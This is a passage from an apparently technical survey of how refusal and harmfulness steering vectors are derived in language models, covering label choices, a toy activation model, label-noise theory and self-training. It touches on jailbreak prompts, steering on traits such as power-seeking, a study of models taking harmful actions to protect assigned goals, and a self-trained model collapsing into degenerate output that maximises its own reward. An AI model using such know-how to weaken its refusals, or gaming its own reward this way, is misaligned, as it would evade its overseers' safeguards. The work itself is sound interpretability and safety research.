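The harmless sets fall in the middle of the jailbreaks along the rejection direction, but the two don't overlap at all along the harmfulness direction. Once the model has accepted a request, the request's position along the rejection direction therefore indicates little about whether it is harmful. However, jailbreaks often use role-play, ciphers or odd strings of characters, while the harmless prompts were ordinary questions. Harmless requests in the same disguises would make a fairer comparison.

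The harmfulness direction also does less of the steering than one might expect. At each layer, Zhao, Guo and colleagues replace it with its projection onto the rejection direction,

$$v_{\text{HD}} = d_{\text{RD}}\,(d_{\text{RD}}^{\top} d_{\text{harm}}),$$

where $d_{\text{RD}}$ is the rejection direction. The term in brackets is a single number, so $v_{\text{HD}}$ is a multiple of $d_{\text{RD}}$. The method reads a prompt's position on two directions and uses both to set the strength of the steering, but the change it makes at any layer lies along the rejection direction. When the method performs well, this is evidence that the harmfulness reading is useful for deciding how hard to steer. It isn't evidence that adding harmfulness to the activations causes refusals.

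Zhao, Guo and colleagues use the vectors at every layer without searching for the best layer. They do rely on the model's behaviour to tune the vectors' strengths, using harmful prompts that it accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses. GPT-4o scores the final replies.

### Separating the trigger from the refusal vector

Lee and colleagues use one vector to decide whether to intervene and another to produce the refusal. For the refusal vector, they took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and followed each with scripted response openings, either refusing ("Sorry I can't") or complying ("Sure! Let me"). Combining every instruction with every opening gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the scripted words and extracted the main axis of variation. Because the openings were scripted, the model did not have to refuse anything.

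Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused all of the harmful test prompts and 96.4% of the harmless ones when this vector was added to every prompt. A vector can evidently cause refusal even if it wasn't derived from a contrast in harm. Because the wording was scripted, however, the vector may partly represent apologetic phrasing. It also comes from activations after the refusal has begun, whereas Ye and colleagues got their best results from the last token before a reply.

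The trigger vector uses external labels. Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in SORRY-Bench, and paired each one with a random Alpaca instruction. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. This search did not use refusals by the model under study. With the trigger in place, Qwen 1.5 refused 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones.

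The trigger may be detecting something other than harm, because the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from Alpaca and differ from the harmful ones in other ways too. In one published pair, the harmful prompt asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner and the harmless one asks why manufacturers should use robots, so tone or subject would separate them just as well. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that the trigger put most of the mathematics problems it was tested on in the harmful group for Llama-3.1-8B. The steered models refused the problems and scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks, and *ALTSTEER* reports scores almost as low in its own comparison. External labels kept the model's refusals out of the trigger but didn't ensure that it detected harm rather than some other difference between the groups.

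Lee and colleagues also built triggers for five narrower subjects, including legal opinions and health questions. They had a language model rewrite 1,300 everyday instructions to fit each subject, used 700 of the rewrites for training, and contrasted each subject with the others. The procedure that produced a trigger for harm also produced one for health, so it is not specific to harm. What a trigger responds to depends on the prompts and labels that the researcher supplies.

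### What each design can support

| Vector | Defining the groups | Filtering prompts | Choosing layer and token | Scoring the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | External labels | First-token refusal score | Effect on first-token refusal score | Refusal phrases and a safety classifier |
| Siu and colleagues | External labels | Overlapping prompts only | Similarity of activations across externally labelled groups | Refusal phrases and a safety classifier |
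| *ALTSTEER*, refusal vector | Self-labels on harmful prompts | None by behaviour | Last template token; all layers for reading, one for steering | GPT-4o, checked against human annotators |
| Zhao, Guo and colleagues, rejection direction | Self-labels on harmful prompts | None by behaviour | Last token; every layer, with strengths tuned on refusals | GPT-4o |
| Zhao, Guo and colleagues, harmfulness direction | External labels | Accepted prompts only | Last token; every layer, with strengths tuned on refusals | GPT-4o |
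| Lee and colleagues, refusal vector | Scripted phrases | None by behaviour | Scripted words; manual search for layers | Refusal rates |
| Lee and colleagues, trigger | External labels | None by behaviour | All prompt tokens; search for the best match to external labels | Refusal rates on externally labelled prompts |

Every row uses the model's refusals, sometimes only in the scoring, which isn't a problem when the claim is about control. The contrast between refused and accepted harmful prompts supports the most specific version of this claim, because large differences in harm can't explain the contrast. But it includes no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether the same vector is involved when a model refuses the Python question.

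The trigger of Lee and colleagues and the harmfulness direction of Zhao, Guo and colleagues have labels better suited to the claim that a vector detects harm. Both would need tests on harmless prompts different from those used to build them, and the trigger has already failed one such test. The vectors of Arditi and colleagues and of Siu and colleagues might also detect harm well, but the groups used to build them differ in refusal as well as in harm.

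None of these designs is enough to show that a vector captures what the model understands as harm. The harmfulness direction comes closest, because the model accepted every prompt used to derive it, so a difference in refusal can't explain the contrast. But its labels still come from the people who assembled the prompt collections.

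## What a vector computed from refusal labels contains

When prompts are grouped by whether the model refuses them, the difference between the groups' mean activations reflects harmfulness, anything else that makes the model refuse, and the coming refusal itself. We can use a simple model of an activation to work out how much each contributes to the resulting vector.

### Three ingredients of an activation

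Give every prompt three features, each equal to 0 or 1. $H$ is 1 if the request is harmful, $S$ is 1 if its wording is alarming, and $R$ is 1 if the model is about to refuse. For the Python question $H = 0$ and $S = 1$, and $R$ depends on the model. Suppose that the activation at the chosen layer and token is

$$x = H\,u + S\,w + R\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $u$, $w$ and $r$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the noise averages out to zero. A researcher who wants a harmfulness direction is looking for $u$.

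Averaging the activations of group $A$ replaces each feature with its frequency in that group, written with a bar. Subtracting the average for group $B$ gives

$$v = (\bar H_A - \bar H_B)\,u + (\bar S_A - \bar S_B)\,w + (\bar R_A - \bar R_B)\,r.$$

However the prompts are sorted, the weight on each direction is the fraction of prompts in $A$ with the corresponding feature minus the fraction in $B$. A feature that is equally common in both groups has zero weight. With self-labels, every prompt in $A$ has $R = 1$ and every prompt in $B$ has $R = 0$, so the weight on $r$ is always 1, the largest possible value. The weight on $u$ reaches 1 only if the model refuses all the harmful prompts and no others.

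### An example with 1,000 prompts

Consider a model that refuses most harmful requests but also reacts to alarming words.

| Prompts | Number | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 400 | 4 | 396 |

The model refuses 494 prompts, of which 440 are harmful, and accepts 506, of which 60 are harmful. The weight on $u$ is therefore $440/494 - 60/506 = 0.77$. Alarming wording appears in 430 of the refused prompts and 70 of the accepted ones, which gives $w$ a weight of 0.73. With external labels, the weight on $u$ is 1 by construction. The weight on $w$ is then $400/500 - 100/500 = 0.60$, and the weight on $r$ is $440/500 - 54/500 = 0.77$. The two vectors are

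$$v_{\text{self}} = 0.77\,u + 0.73\,w + 1.00\,r, \qquad v_{\text{ext}} = 1.00\,u + 0.60\,w + 0.77\,r.$$

The cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.53 for the self-labelled vector and 0.72 for the externally labelled one. External labels help, but they don't isolate harm. Harmful requests contain more alarming words, and the model refuses them more often, so even correct labels correlate with both alarming wording and refusal.

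The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, largely because they share the same unwanted components. A researcher who computed both might wrongly conclude that the choice of labels hardly matters. Steering with them might not reveal the difference either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers two models and five traits, reports that many geometrically distinct vectors produce the same behaviour.

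### When wrong labels only shorten the vector

Self-labels leave the vector's direction unchanged if the model's errors are random and the activations contain no trace of the coming refusal. The second condition removes the term $R\,r$. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) describes random label errors as contamination. Its motivating example is a detector that cannot collect a pure sample of neutrons because gamma rays are always present. Similarly, a share $\pi_1$ of the refused group is harmless and a share $\pi_0$ of the accepted group is harmful.

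If the errors are random, the misplaced prompts are typical of the kind they really belong to. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ as the true mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, the refused group has mean $(1-\pi_1)\mu_1 + \pi_1\mu_0$ and the accepted group has mean $(1-\pi_0)\mu_0 + \pi_0\mu_1$. Subtracting gives

$$v = (1 - \pi_0 - \pi_1)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Random labeling errors shorten the vector without changing its direction, provided that $\pi_0 + \pi_1 < 1$. If the sum exceeds 1, the vector points in the opposite direction. In the example, $\pi_1 = 54/494$ and $\pi_0 = 60/506$, so random errors at these rates would shrink the vector to 77% of its length. Its weights on $u$ and $w$ would fall from 1 and 0.60 to 0.77 and 0.46, and its cosine with $u$ would stay at 0.86. Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ can make up for the lost length. However, the noise in the two averages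 doesn't shrink with the vector, so matching the accuracy of correct labels would take about 1.7 times as many prompts.

This robustness is a particular strength of the difference of means. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) study labels that each flip with the same probability $\rho$, which makes the shrinking factor $1 - 2\rho$. They prove that a loss whose best solution is a difference of means gives the same classifier with or without the flips. Many standard linear classifiers, including logistic regression and support vector machines, lack this protection, and Long and Servedio (2010) constructed data on which any rate of random flipping can reduce them to guessing. On a small version of that data with 40% of the labels flipped, a standard support vector loss gave an average error rate of 42%, while the loss of van Rooyen and colleagues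 gave no errors. Strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small, gives the standard methods much of the same protection. Random contamination also leaves rankings usable. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that one can optimise AUROC on contaminated groups without knowing the error rates.

Steering vectors behave much as this theory predicts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) took 800 pairs of contrasting answers for each of six behaviours, such as power-seeking and survival instinct, and swapped the labels on up to 40% of the pairs. The vectors became much shorter but barely changed direction. Because the researchers had fixed the steering strength in advance, steering weakened noticeably once they swapped more than about 20% of the pairs.

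Refusal labels only partly satisfy the first condition. When a model answers a borderline prompt on one try and refuses it on the next, the difference is due to chance after the prompt's activations are computed, so the activations cannot reflect it. The second condition is harder to meet, because the activations at the closing tokens of the template, where most researchers read them, may already reflect a coming refusal. Random errors are harmless only where the activations carry no trace of refusal. If the errors in the example were random but the activations carried $R$, the weights would be 0.77, 0.46 and 1, and the cosine with $u$ would drop from 0.86 to 0.57.

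### When wrong labels turn the vector

The model's errors in the example depend on how a prompt is worded. It wrongly refuses half of the harmless prompts with alarming wording and 1% of those with plain wording. As a result, 50 of the 54 harmless prompts in the refused group have alarming wording, compared with one in five harmless prompts overall. Alarming wording is rare among the harmful prompts that the model accepts. These misplaced prompts raise the weight on $w$ to 0.73, compared with 0.46 if the errors were random. Even if the activations contained no information about refusal, the cosine with $u$ would fall from 0.86 to 0.73.

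Anderson and colleagues created a comparable situation by replacing some of their pairs with pairs for a second behaviour. This time the vector turned towards the second behaviour, and steering usually produced some of it as well. They warn that this unintended behaviour may go unnoticed, because replacing a moderate share of the pairs has little effect on steering for the intended trait. Increasing the training set from 800 pairs to 8,068 did not remove the effect.

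They also tried a robust estimator, an average that gives less weight to points far from the centre. It corrected most of the damage when the two behaviours had opposing vectors. It was less reliable when the vectors were similar, with cosines near 0.8, and in one case it turned the result further towards the wrong behaviour, apparently because it treated the legitimate examples as outliers. Harm and alarming wording are related in much the same way. A harmless question about killing a process may lie close to the other refused prompts, so a robust average would probably not give it much less weight.

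*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a more encouraging result for labeling errors that depend on the example. If every example's probability of being mislabeled is below one half, the correct label is still the more common one for each kind of example. With enough data, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible will therefore also predict the true labels as well as possible.

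This guarantee doesn't cover the self-labelled vector. Menon and colleagues assume a classifier that can take any shape, whereas a steering vector is a single direction. The condition on errors can also fail. In the example, the model refuses exactly half of the harmless prompts with alarming wording, which is already too many, and a model that refuses the Python question every time has an error probability of 1 for that question. A more flexible classifier would in that case learn the mistake more accurately.

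### Removing the disagreement prompts

As the previous section described, some researchers drop the prompts on which the model's behaviour and the external label disagree. In the example this removes 114 prompts and leaves 440 refused harmful ones and 446 accepted harmless ones. Of these, 380 and 50 have alarming wording, so the vector becomes

$$v_{\text{filtered}} = 1.00\,u + 0.75\,w + 1.00\,r.$$

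The vector's cosine with $u$ is 0.62, which is better than with self-labels but worse than with unfiltered external labels. The group averages are further apart than with either other set of labels, so a plot would show the two groups more clearly separated.

The loss of information is more serious than the change in cosine. Every remaining prompt has $H = R$, and its activation is

$$x = H\,(u + r) + S\,w + \text{noise}.$$

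The directions $u$ and $r$ now appear only as a sum. They receive equal weights no matter how a researcher regroups or reweights these 886 prompts, so no comparison can separate harm from refusal. Collecting more prompts and filtering them the same way would not help.

Harm and refusal now always occur together, like the instruction to lie and the lie itself in the earlier example, so the data can't separate them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that in theory a couple of counterexamples are enough to separate two such concepts. To test this in practice, they generated sentences with known labels for tense, voice, sentiment and subject, and gradually increased how often pairs of these concepts occurred together. Classifiers trained on the activations of two small models recovered the concepts steadily up to a correlation of about 0.5 and did worse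 beyond it. Harm and refusal have a correlation of 1 after filtering and 0.77 before it, so restoring the 114 discarded prompts would still leave the correlation in the range where those classifiers did worse.

### Comparing like with like

The disagreement prompts let a researcher compare harmful prompts with harmless ones that have the same type of wording and received the same response. This comparison is better because a feature cancels when it is equally common in both groups. For example, the refused prompts with alarming wording include 380 harmful and 50 harmless ones. Both groups have $S = 1$ and $R = 1$, so subtracting their means leaves only $u$ and noise. The other three combinations of wording and response also contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and averaging the four differences recovers $u$.

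The self-label has a legitimate use here because it records the model's response, which the comparison must hold fixed. In this model, regressing the activations on $H$, $S$ and $R$ together would also hold the response fixed. After filtering, neither method works, because no harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with the same response.

Matching reduces precision because some combinations are rare. The model refused only four harmless prompts with plain wording, and in a simple average of the four differences, those four prompts would contribute most of the noise. A better average weights each difference by $n_1 n_0/(n_1+n_0)$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts it compares. Even with this weighting, the 1,000 prompts give only about as much precision as 400 would in an ordinary comparison of equal-sized groups.

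The table lists what each comparison would give in the example.

| Comparison | Weight on $u$ (harm) | Weight on $w$ (wording) | Weight on $r$ (refusal) | Cosine with $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused against accepted | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Refused harmful against accepted harmless | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Harmful against harmless | 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Harmful against harmless, alarming wording only | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
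| Harmful against harmless, accepted only | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Harmful against harmless, same wording and response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refused against accepted, harmful only | 0 | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |

Pairs such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" have similar wording but get different responses, so some refusal remains in the vector. Zhao, Guo and colleagues used the comparison among accepted prompts to compute their harmfulness direction in *AdaSteer*, and here it gives a vector very close to $u$.

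That success depends on the example having few other features. Real prompts also differ in topic, length and style, and matching controls only for the features that someone has recorded. Holding the response fixed can even create a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The model rarely refuses harmless prompts unless their wording is alarming, so among refused prompts, alarming wording is slightly more common in the harmless ones (93%) than in the harmful ones (86%). Any unrecorded cause of refusal would produce a similar imbalance.

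Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, match examples without naming the features in advance. They take conversations that a safety dataset grades as most unsafe, and pair the activation at each token of the reply with the most similar activation from a safe conversation. They subtract within each pair and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to break the differences into a few recurring directions. The plain difference of means mixed several subjects, including hacking, explosives and grooming, with directions that made replies describe the request as illegal. Refusal-like content can thus enter a vector even when the labels concern only safety. Their matching could reduce the difference a researcher wants to measure, because the most similar safe example may also be the one closest to being unsafe.

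### Comparing harmful prompts with each other

The last row of the table corresponds to the refusal vector in *ALTSTEER* and the rejection direction in *AdaSteer*. Harm cancels completely in that row, but only because all harmful prompts are equally harmful in the model of activations. In practice, the refused ones are probably more harmful on average.

Suppose $H$ can take any value from 0 to 1, and averages 0.8 for the refused harmful prompts and 0.5 for the accepted ones. The vector then contains $0.3\,u$, and its cosine with $u$ rises from 0 to 0.26. External labels that only mark prompts as harmful can't show this, because every prompt in the comparison has the same label.

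Language models do seem to grade harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) asked models which of two harmful actions was more severe, and fitted a single score $s$ to each action so that the probability of judging action $i$ worse than action $j$ was close to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

The order of the fitted scores matched the models' preferences on 98% of pairs. These preferences are only indirect evidence that a model's activations represent how harmful a request is, because they concern actions the model itself might take, not users' requests, and come from the models' answers instead of their activations.

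Degrees of harm also affect the comparison among accepted prompts. If the accepted harmful prompts have an average severity of 0.5, the weight on $u$ falls from 1 to 0.5 while the weight on $w$ stays at 0.22, and the cosine drops from 0.98 to 0.91. A researcher can reduce both problems by grading prompts for severity and comparing those with similar grades.

### The mean difference and the best separating direction

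A difference of means is often a poor way of telling two groups apart, because it ignores how widely each group spreads. If the groups differ a little along a direction on which prompts barely vary, that direction can be a better guide than one with a larger gap and a much larger spread. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this with

$$w_{\text{Fisher}} \propto \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within the groups.

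A vector can steer well but detect poorly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best separating direction, the difference of means and many directions between them in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best separating direction had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. Directions closer to the difference of means steered better. For truthfulness, the best separating direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

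Two other studies also suggest that a weak difference of means doesn't show that the model lacks the information. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the two groups in the nine least steerable datasets overlapped along the difference of means but hardly at all along a direction found by logistic regression. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that, in a Gemma model, a classifier using the whole activation separated posts about self-harm from other posts well, although the difference of means did not. It concluded that the signal was spread across many dimensions.

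A better method of separation does not correct the labels, and with self-labels it can make the vector worse. Suppose the noise in the example has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. Fisher's correction then raises the cosine with $u$ from 0.72 to 0.94 for the external labels, but lowers it from 0.53 to 0.33 for the self-labels. $R$ never varies within the refused group or within the accepted group, so $r$ is the most reliable guide to the self-label. The correction therefore gives $r$ a large weight, which makes the vector more accurate at predicting refusal.

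Other trained classifiers have a related problem. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, prove that for most common training objectives the labels matter only through the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. For two groups of equal size, this average is half the difference of their means. The labels therefore affect a logistic regression trained on refusals through the same mixture of harm, wording and refusal, which the regression then adjusts for how the activations vary.

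Sadeghi and Becker also saw this happen in an experiment on knowledge instead of harm. To find a direction for missing knowledge, they labelled a factual question "unknown" if none of a model's six answers was correct. The models often declined to answer, and these abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" group. They therefore describe their difference of means as mainly separating questions the model will abstain on from questions it will answer correctly.

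### Limits of the linear model

Real activations satisfy this model's assumptions only approximately. The directions may not be perpendicular, although Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between their harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. If $u$ and $r$ had that cosine in the example, the self-labelled vector's similarity to $u$ would rise from 0.53 to 0.58.

The relative strength of the features matters more. In the model, $u$, $w$ and $r$ have equal lengths, but Zhao and colleagues find that harmfulness dominates at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal dominates at the end of the template. The self-labelled vector would have a cosine of 0.73 with $u$ if $r$ were zero, and 0.34 if $r$ were twice as long. The same labels can therefore give quite different vectors at two tokens a few places apart.

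Adding up separate features also leaves out interactions between them. For example, the word "kill" may affect the activation differently when "Python" follows it, in which case no fixed direction $w$ describes alarming wording in every prompt. Matching prompts on wording still helps, but the remaining difference is then specific to that wording.

Harm may not have a single direction. Zhao and colleagues find that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. The $u$ in a difference of means would then be an average over the categories in the prompts. Refusal labels also affect that average, because a category the model reliably refuses contributes more to the refused group than one it often answers. If a model refuses nearly all requests about weapons but answers many about fraud, its self-labelled vector will be weighted towards weapons, and it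 may give low scores to fraudulent requests that the model represents as harmful in a different direction.

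## What self-training research shows about learning from one's own labels

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have trained models on labels predicted by the same model or another one, mainly because true labels are expensive. This method, called self-training, sometimes produces a model more accurate than the one that supplied the labels. If the same held for refusals, a researcher could start with a model's own flawed labels and still find a good harmfulness direction.

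The comparison with self-training is limited because a refusal isn't always a guess about harm, in the way that a classifier's label "cat" is a guess about what a photograph shows. A model may also refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because of company policy.

### Pseudo-labelling and confirmation bias

The usual form of self-training is pseudo-labelling. Rodemann, Goschenhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection*, describe it as a cycle:

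1. Fit a model to a small set of examples with true labels.
2. Use the model to predict labels for a much larger unlabelled set.
3. Keep the predictions that pass some test, usually a minimum confidence.
4. Add those examples to the training set as if the predictions were true, refit the model, and return to step 2.

Suppose annotators have labelled a hundred prompts, and most of those containing the word "kill" happen to be harmful. A classifier trained on them might assign a 97% chance of being harmful to a harmless question about how to kill a Python process. Self-training then adds the question to the training set, labelled harmful, and the next classifier will associate "kill" with harm even more strongly.

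Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied this reinforcement of a model's own errors, known as confirmation bias. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the network true labels for only 500 or 4,000 of them. After ten passes through the labelled images, the network trained on all of them, labelled and unlabelled, and its predictions in each pass became the labels for the next. This version skipped step 3 and kept every prediction as a set of probabilities.

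They tried two remedies. One, called mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same random proportion, so a mix of 70% cat and 30% truck gets a 70/30 label. This discourages extreme confidence. The other puts at least 16 images with true labels into every training batch of 100. If only 500 images had labels, random sampling would put about one in each batch. The table shows the percentage of validation images that the network got wrong.

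| Method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

With 500 labels, the naive method misclassified more than half of the images. A network trained on only the 500 labelled images had a test error of about 44%, so the pseudo-labels apparently did more harm than good, although that network also benefited from extra regularisation. Arazo and colleagues also found that training on pseudo-labels greatly increased the network's confidence in its wrong predictions over time, and that both remedies slowed this increase.

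These networks are tiny by current standards, but the comparison between the columns still matters because confirmation bias did the most damage where true labels were scarcest, and a vector computed only from a model's refusals uses no true labels.

### Why confidence thresholds keep confident errors

Many later methods do filter by confidence. Let $\hat y$ be the most likely class for an unlabelled example and $z$ the probability that the model gives it. In the formula that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, use for such methods, the example adds

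$$-\mathbf{1}(z > t)\,\log p_{\hat y}$$

to the training loss. The first factor is 1 if $z$ exceeds the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the pseudo-label. FixMatch, then a leading method, set $t$ at 0.95.

The threshold discards examples on which the model has low confidence, which removes many random errors. But an error made with 97% confidence passes, and training on it pushes that confidence higher, so the threshold is even less likely to remove it in the next round. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested FixMatch on photographs of birds, with true labels for 15% of them. As they increased the number of species from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and FixMatch's test accuracy dropped rapidly, despite the threshold.

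Rodemann and colleagues trace some of this overconfidence to the first model, which may have overfitted its few labelled examples. They therefore evaluate each pseudo-label by averaging over many plausible settings of the model's parameters, and this beat the usual criteria on high-dimensional data. Averaging helps when the overconfidence comes from one particular fit. But if nearly every harmful prompt in the labelled set contains alarming words and nearly every harmless one lacks them, most plausible models may well misclassify the Python question in the same way, and averaging won't correct the error.

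### When a student improves on its teacher

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that self-training can also correct errors under certain conditions. A student model is trained to fit the teacher's pseudo-labels and to give neighbouring examples the same label. Two examples are neighbours if small changes or standard transformations can make them identical. If a few mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, the student best meets both objectives by giving those few the correct label instead of the teacher's.

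The proof needs three assumptions. The teacher must be wrong on less than a third of each class. Any small set of examples from a class must expand, meaning that the set and its neighbours in that class are together at least $c$ times as large as the set alone, with $c$ above 3. And the classes must be well separated, so that only a small share $\mu$ of examples can change class under a small transformation. The student's error then satisfies

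$$\text{Err}_{\text{student}} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{teacher}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

With $c = 5$ and $\mu = 0$, the student makes at most half as many errors as its teacher.

The example of 1,000 prompts from the previous section easily meets the first assumption, since the self-labels are wrong for 12% of the harmful prompts and 11% of the harmless ones, but expansion is a problem. Of the harmless prompts with alarming wording, the model refuses 50 and accepts 50. If neighbours must have similar wording, the 50 refused prompts and their neighbours total only 100, so $c = 2$.

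Allowing paraphrases would enlarge the neighbourhoods, because "How can I stop a Python process?" would become a neighbour of the original question. But replacing "kill" with "stop" also turns "How do I kill a person?" into "How do I stop a person?" These are different requests, so linking them weakens the separation between the classes. A difference of means also has no step that makes neighbouring prompts receive the same label, so the theorem would not cover it even if the prompts met every assumption.

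Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, ask whether self-training can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading feature, which is closer to the problem of alarming wording. In their setting, the feature correlates with the label in the labelled data but is independent of it in the unlabelled data. They prove that self-training then drives a linear classifier's weight on the feature towards zero. The proof also assumes that the real signal forms well-separated clusters, and that the first classifier is fairly accurate and does not rely too heavily on the misleading feature.

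That last requirement matters in practice. Chen and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 95% of the labelled images and was random in the unlabelled ones. Self-training raised the classifier's accuracy from 82% to 91%. When colour matched the digit in 97% of the labelled images, the initial classifier was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered its accuracy to 67%.

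A researcher could try to meet the first condition by collecting unlabelled prompts in which alarming wording is equally common among harmful and harmless requests. In the example, such wording appears in 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones. The conditions for other guarantees are harder to meet. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a result for simple two-layer networks that assumes the initial labels contain no errors, which rules out refusal labels.

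### Relabelling the 1,000 prompts

The example can also show what repeated relabelling does to a refusal vector. The process starts with the self-labelled vector, $0.77\,u + 0.73\,w + 1.00\,r$, where $u$ stands for harm, $w$ for alarming wording and $r$ for the coming refusal. Each prompt's score is the dot product of this vector with the prompt's activation, leaving out the noise. The cut is 1.26, midway between the average scores of the refused and accepted groups, and every prompt that scores above it gets the new label "harmful".

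| Request | Response | Number | Score | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | Refused | 380 | 2.50 | Harmful |
| Harmful, alarming wording | Accepted | 20 | 1.50 | Harmful (corrected) |
| Harmful, plain wording | Refused | 60 | 1.77 | Harmful |
| Harmful, plain wording | Accepted | 40 | 0.77 | Harmless (still wrong) |
| Harmless, alarming wording | Refused | 50 | 1.73 | Harmful (still wrong) |
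| Harmless, alarming wording | Accepted | 50 | 0.73 | Harmless |
| Harmless, plain wording | Refused | 4 | 1.00 | Harmless (corrected) |
| Harmless, plain wording | Accepted | 396 | 0.00 | Harmless |

Errors against true harm fall from 114 to 90. Because the three weights are similar, the rule works like a majority vote among harm, wording and refusal. The 24 corrected prompts are lapses in the model's usual behaviour, such as when it answered a weapon request written in plainly violent language. Harm and wording agree on these prompts, so the rule overrides the refusal label. On the other 90, wording and refusal agree, so the rule overrides harm. The Python question is one of these if the model refused it.

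A second round gives the vector $0.82\,u + 0.78\,w + 0.95\,r$ and raises the cosine with $u$ from 0.53 to 0.55. The new vector assigns every prompt the same label as before, so the procedure stops. The 90 remaining errors are systematic, and relabelling has removed the ones that looked random.

Adding a confidence threshold does not help. The 24 corrected prompts lie closest to the cut, so a moderate threshold would discard them and keep all 90 wrong labels. A strict threshold would keep only the 380 prompts with all three features and the 396 with none, all of which are labeled correctly. But the vector computed from them weights $u$, $w$ and $r$ equally, and relabeling all thousand prompts with it produces the same 90 errors.

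Relabelling by projection adds errors even when the original labels are all correct. The externally labelled vector, $1.00\,u + 0.60\,w + 0.77\,r$, also puts those 90 prompts on the wrong side of its midpoint, so a researcher who "cleaned" 1,000 correct labels this way would end up with 910 correct ones. These errors arise because the vector responds to wording and refusal as well as harm.

If the activations carry no trace of the coming refusal (no $r$ component), the first relabelling corrects all 114 errors. The margin is thin at first but widens in the next round. Harmful prompts with plain wording score 0.77 and harmless ones with alarming wording score 0.73, while the cut is at 0.76. If the four combinations of harm and wording were also equally common, with the same refusal rates, the second vector would contain harm alone, much as Chen and colleagues prove in their setting. In the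 original example, restoring a refusal component half as long as the harm component brings back all 90 errors.

So the main problem is that the activations contain a trace of the coming refusal, which lets the vector reproduce the label whether or not the request is harmful. Using activations from an earlier token, where Zhao and colleagues find that harmfulness is represented more strongly than refusal, should make a loop like this less likely to keep repeating its mistakes.

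### Language models that learn from their own answers

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer as the label. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded each solution that reached that answer.

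At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. The model's peak accuracy on three held-out competition tests was roughly double the original model's. On the hardest training set, with over 17,000 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on true answers kept improving. The self-assigned reward jumped when performance collapsed. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 solutions agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar experiments in which a model learned to answer "0".

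The collapse follows from the objective. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability towards 1 whether or not it is correct. In an idealised version, where training also penalises departures from the current model with strength $\beta$, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

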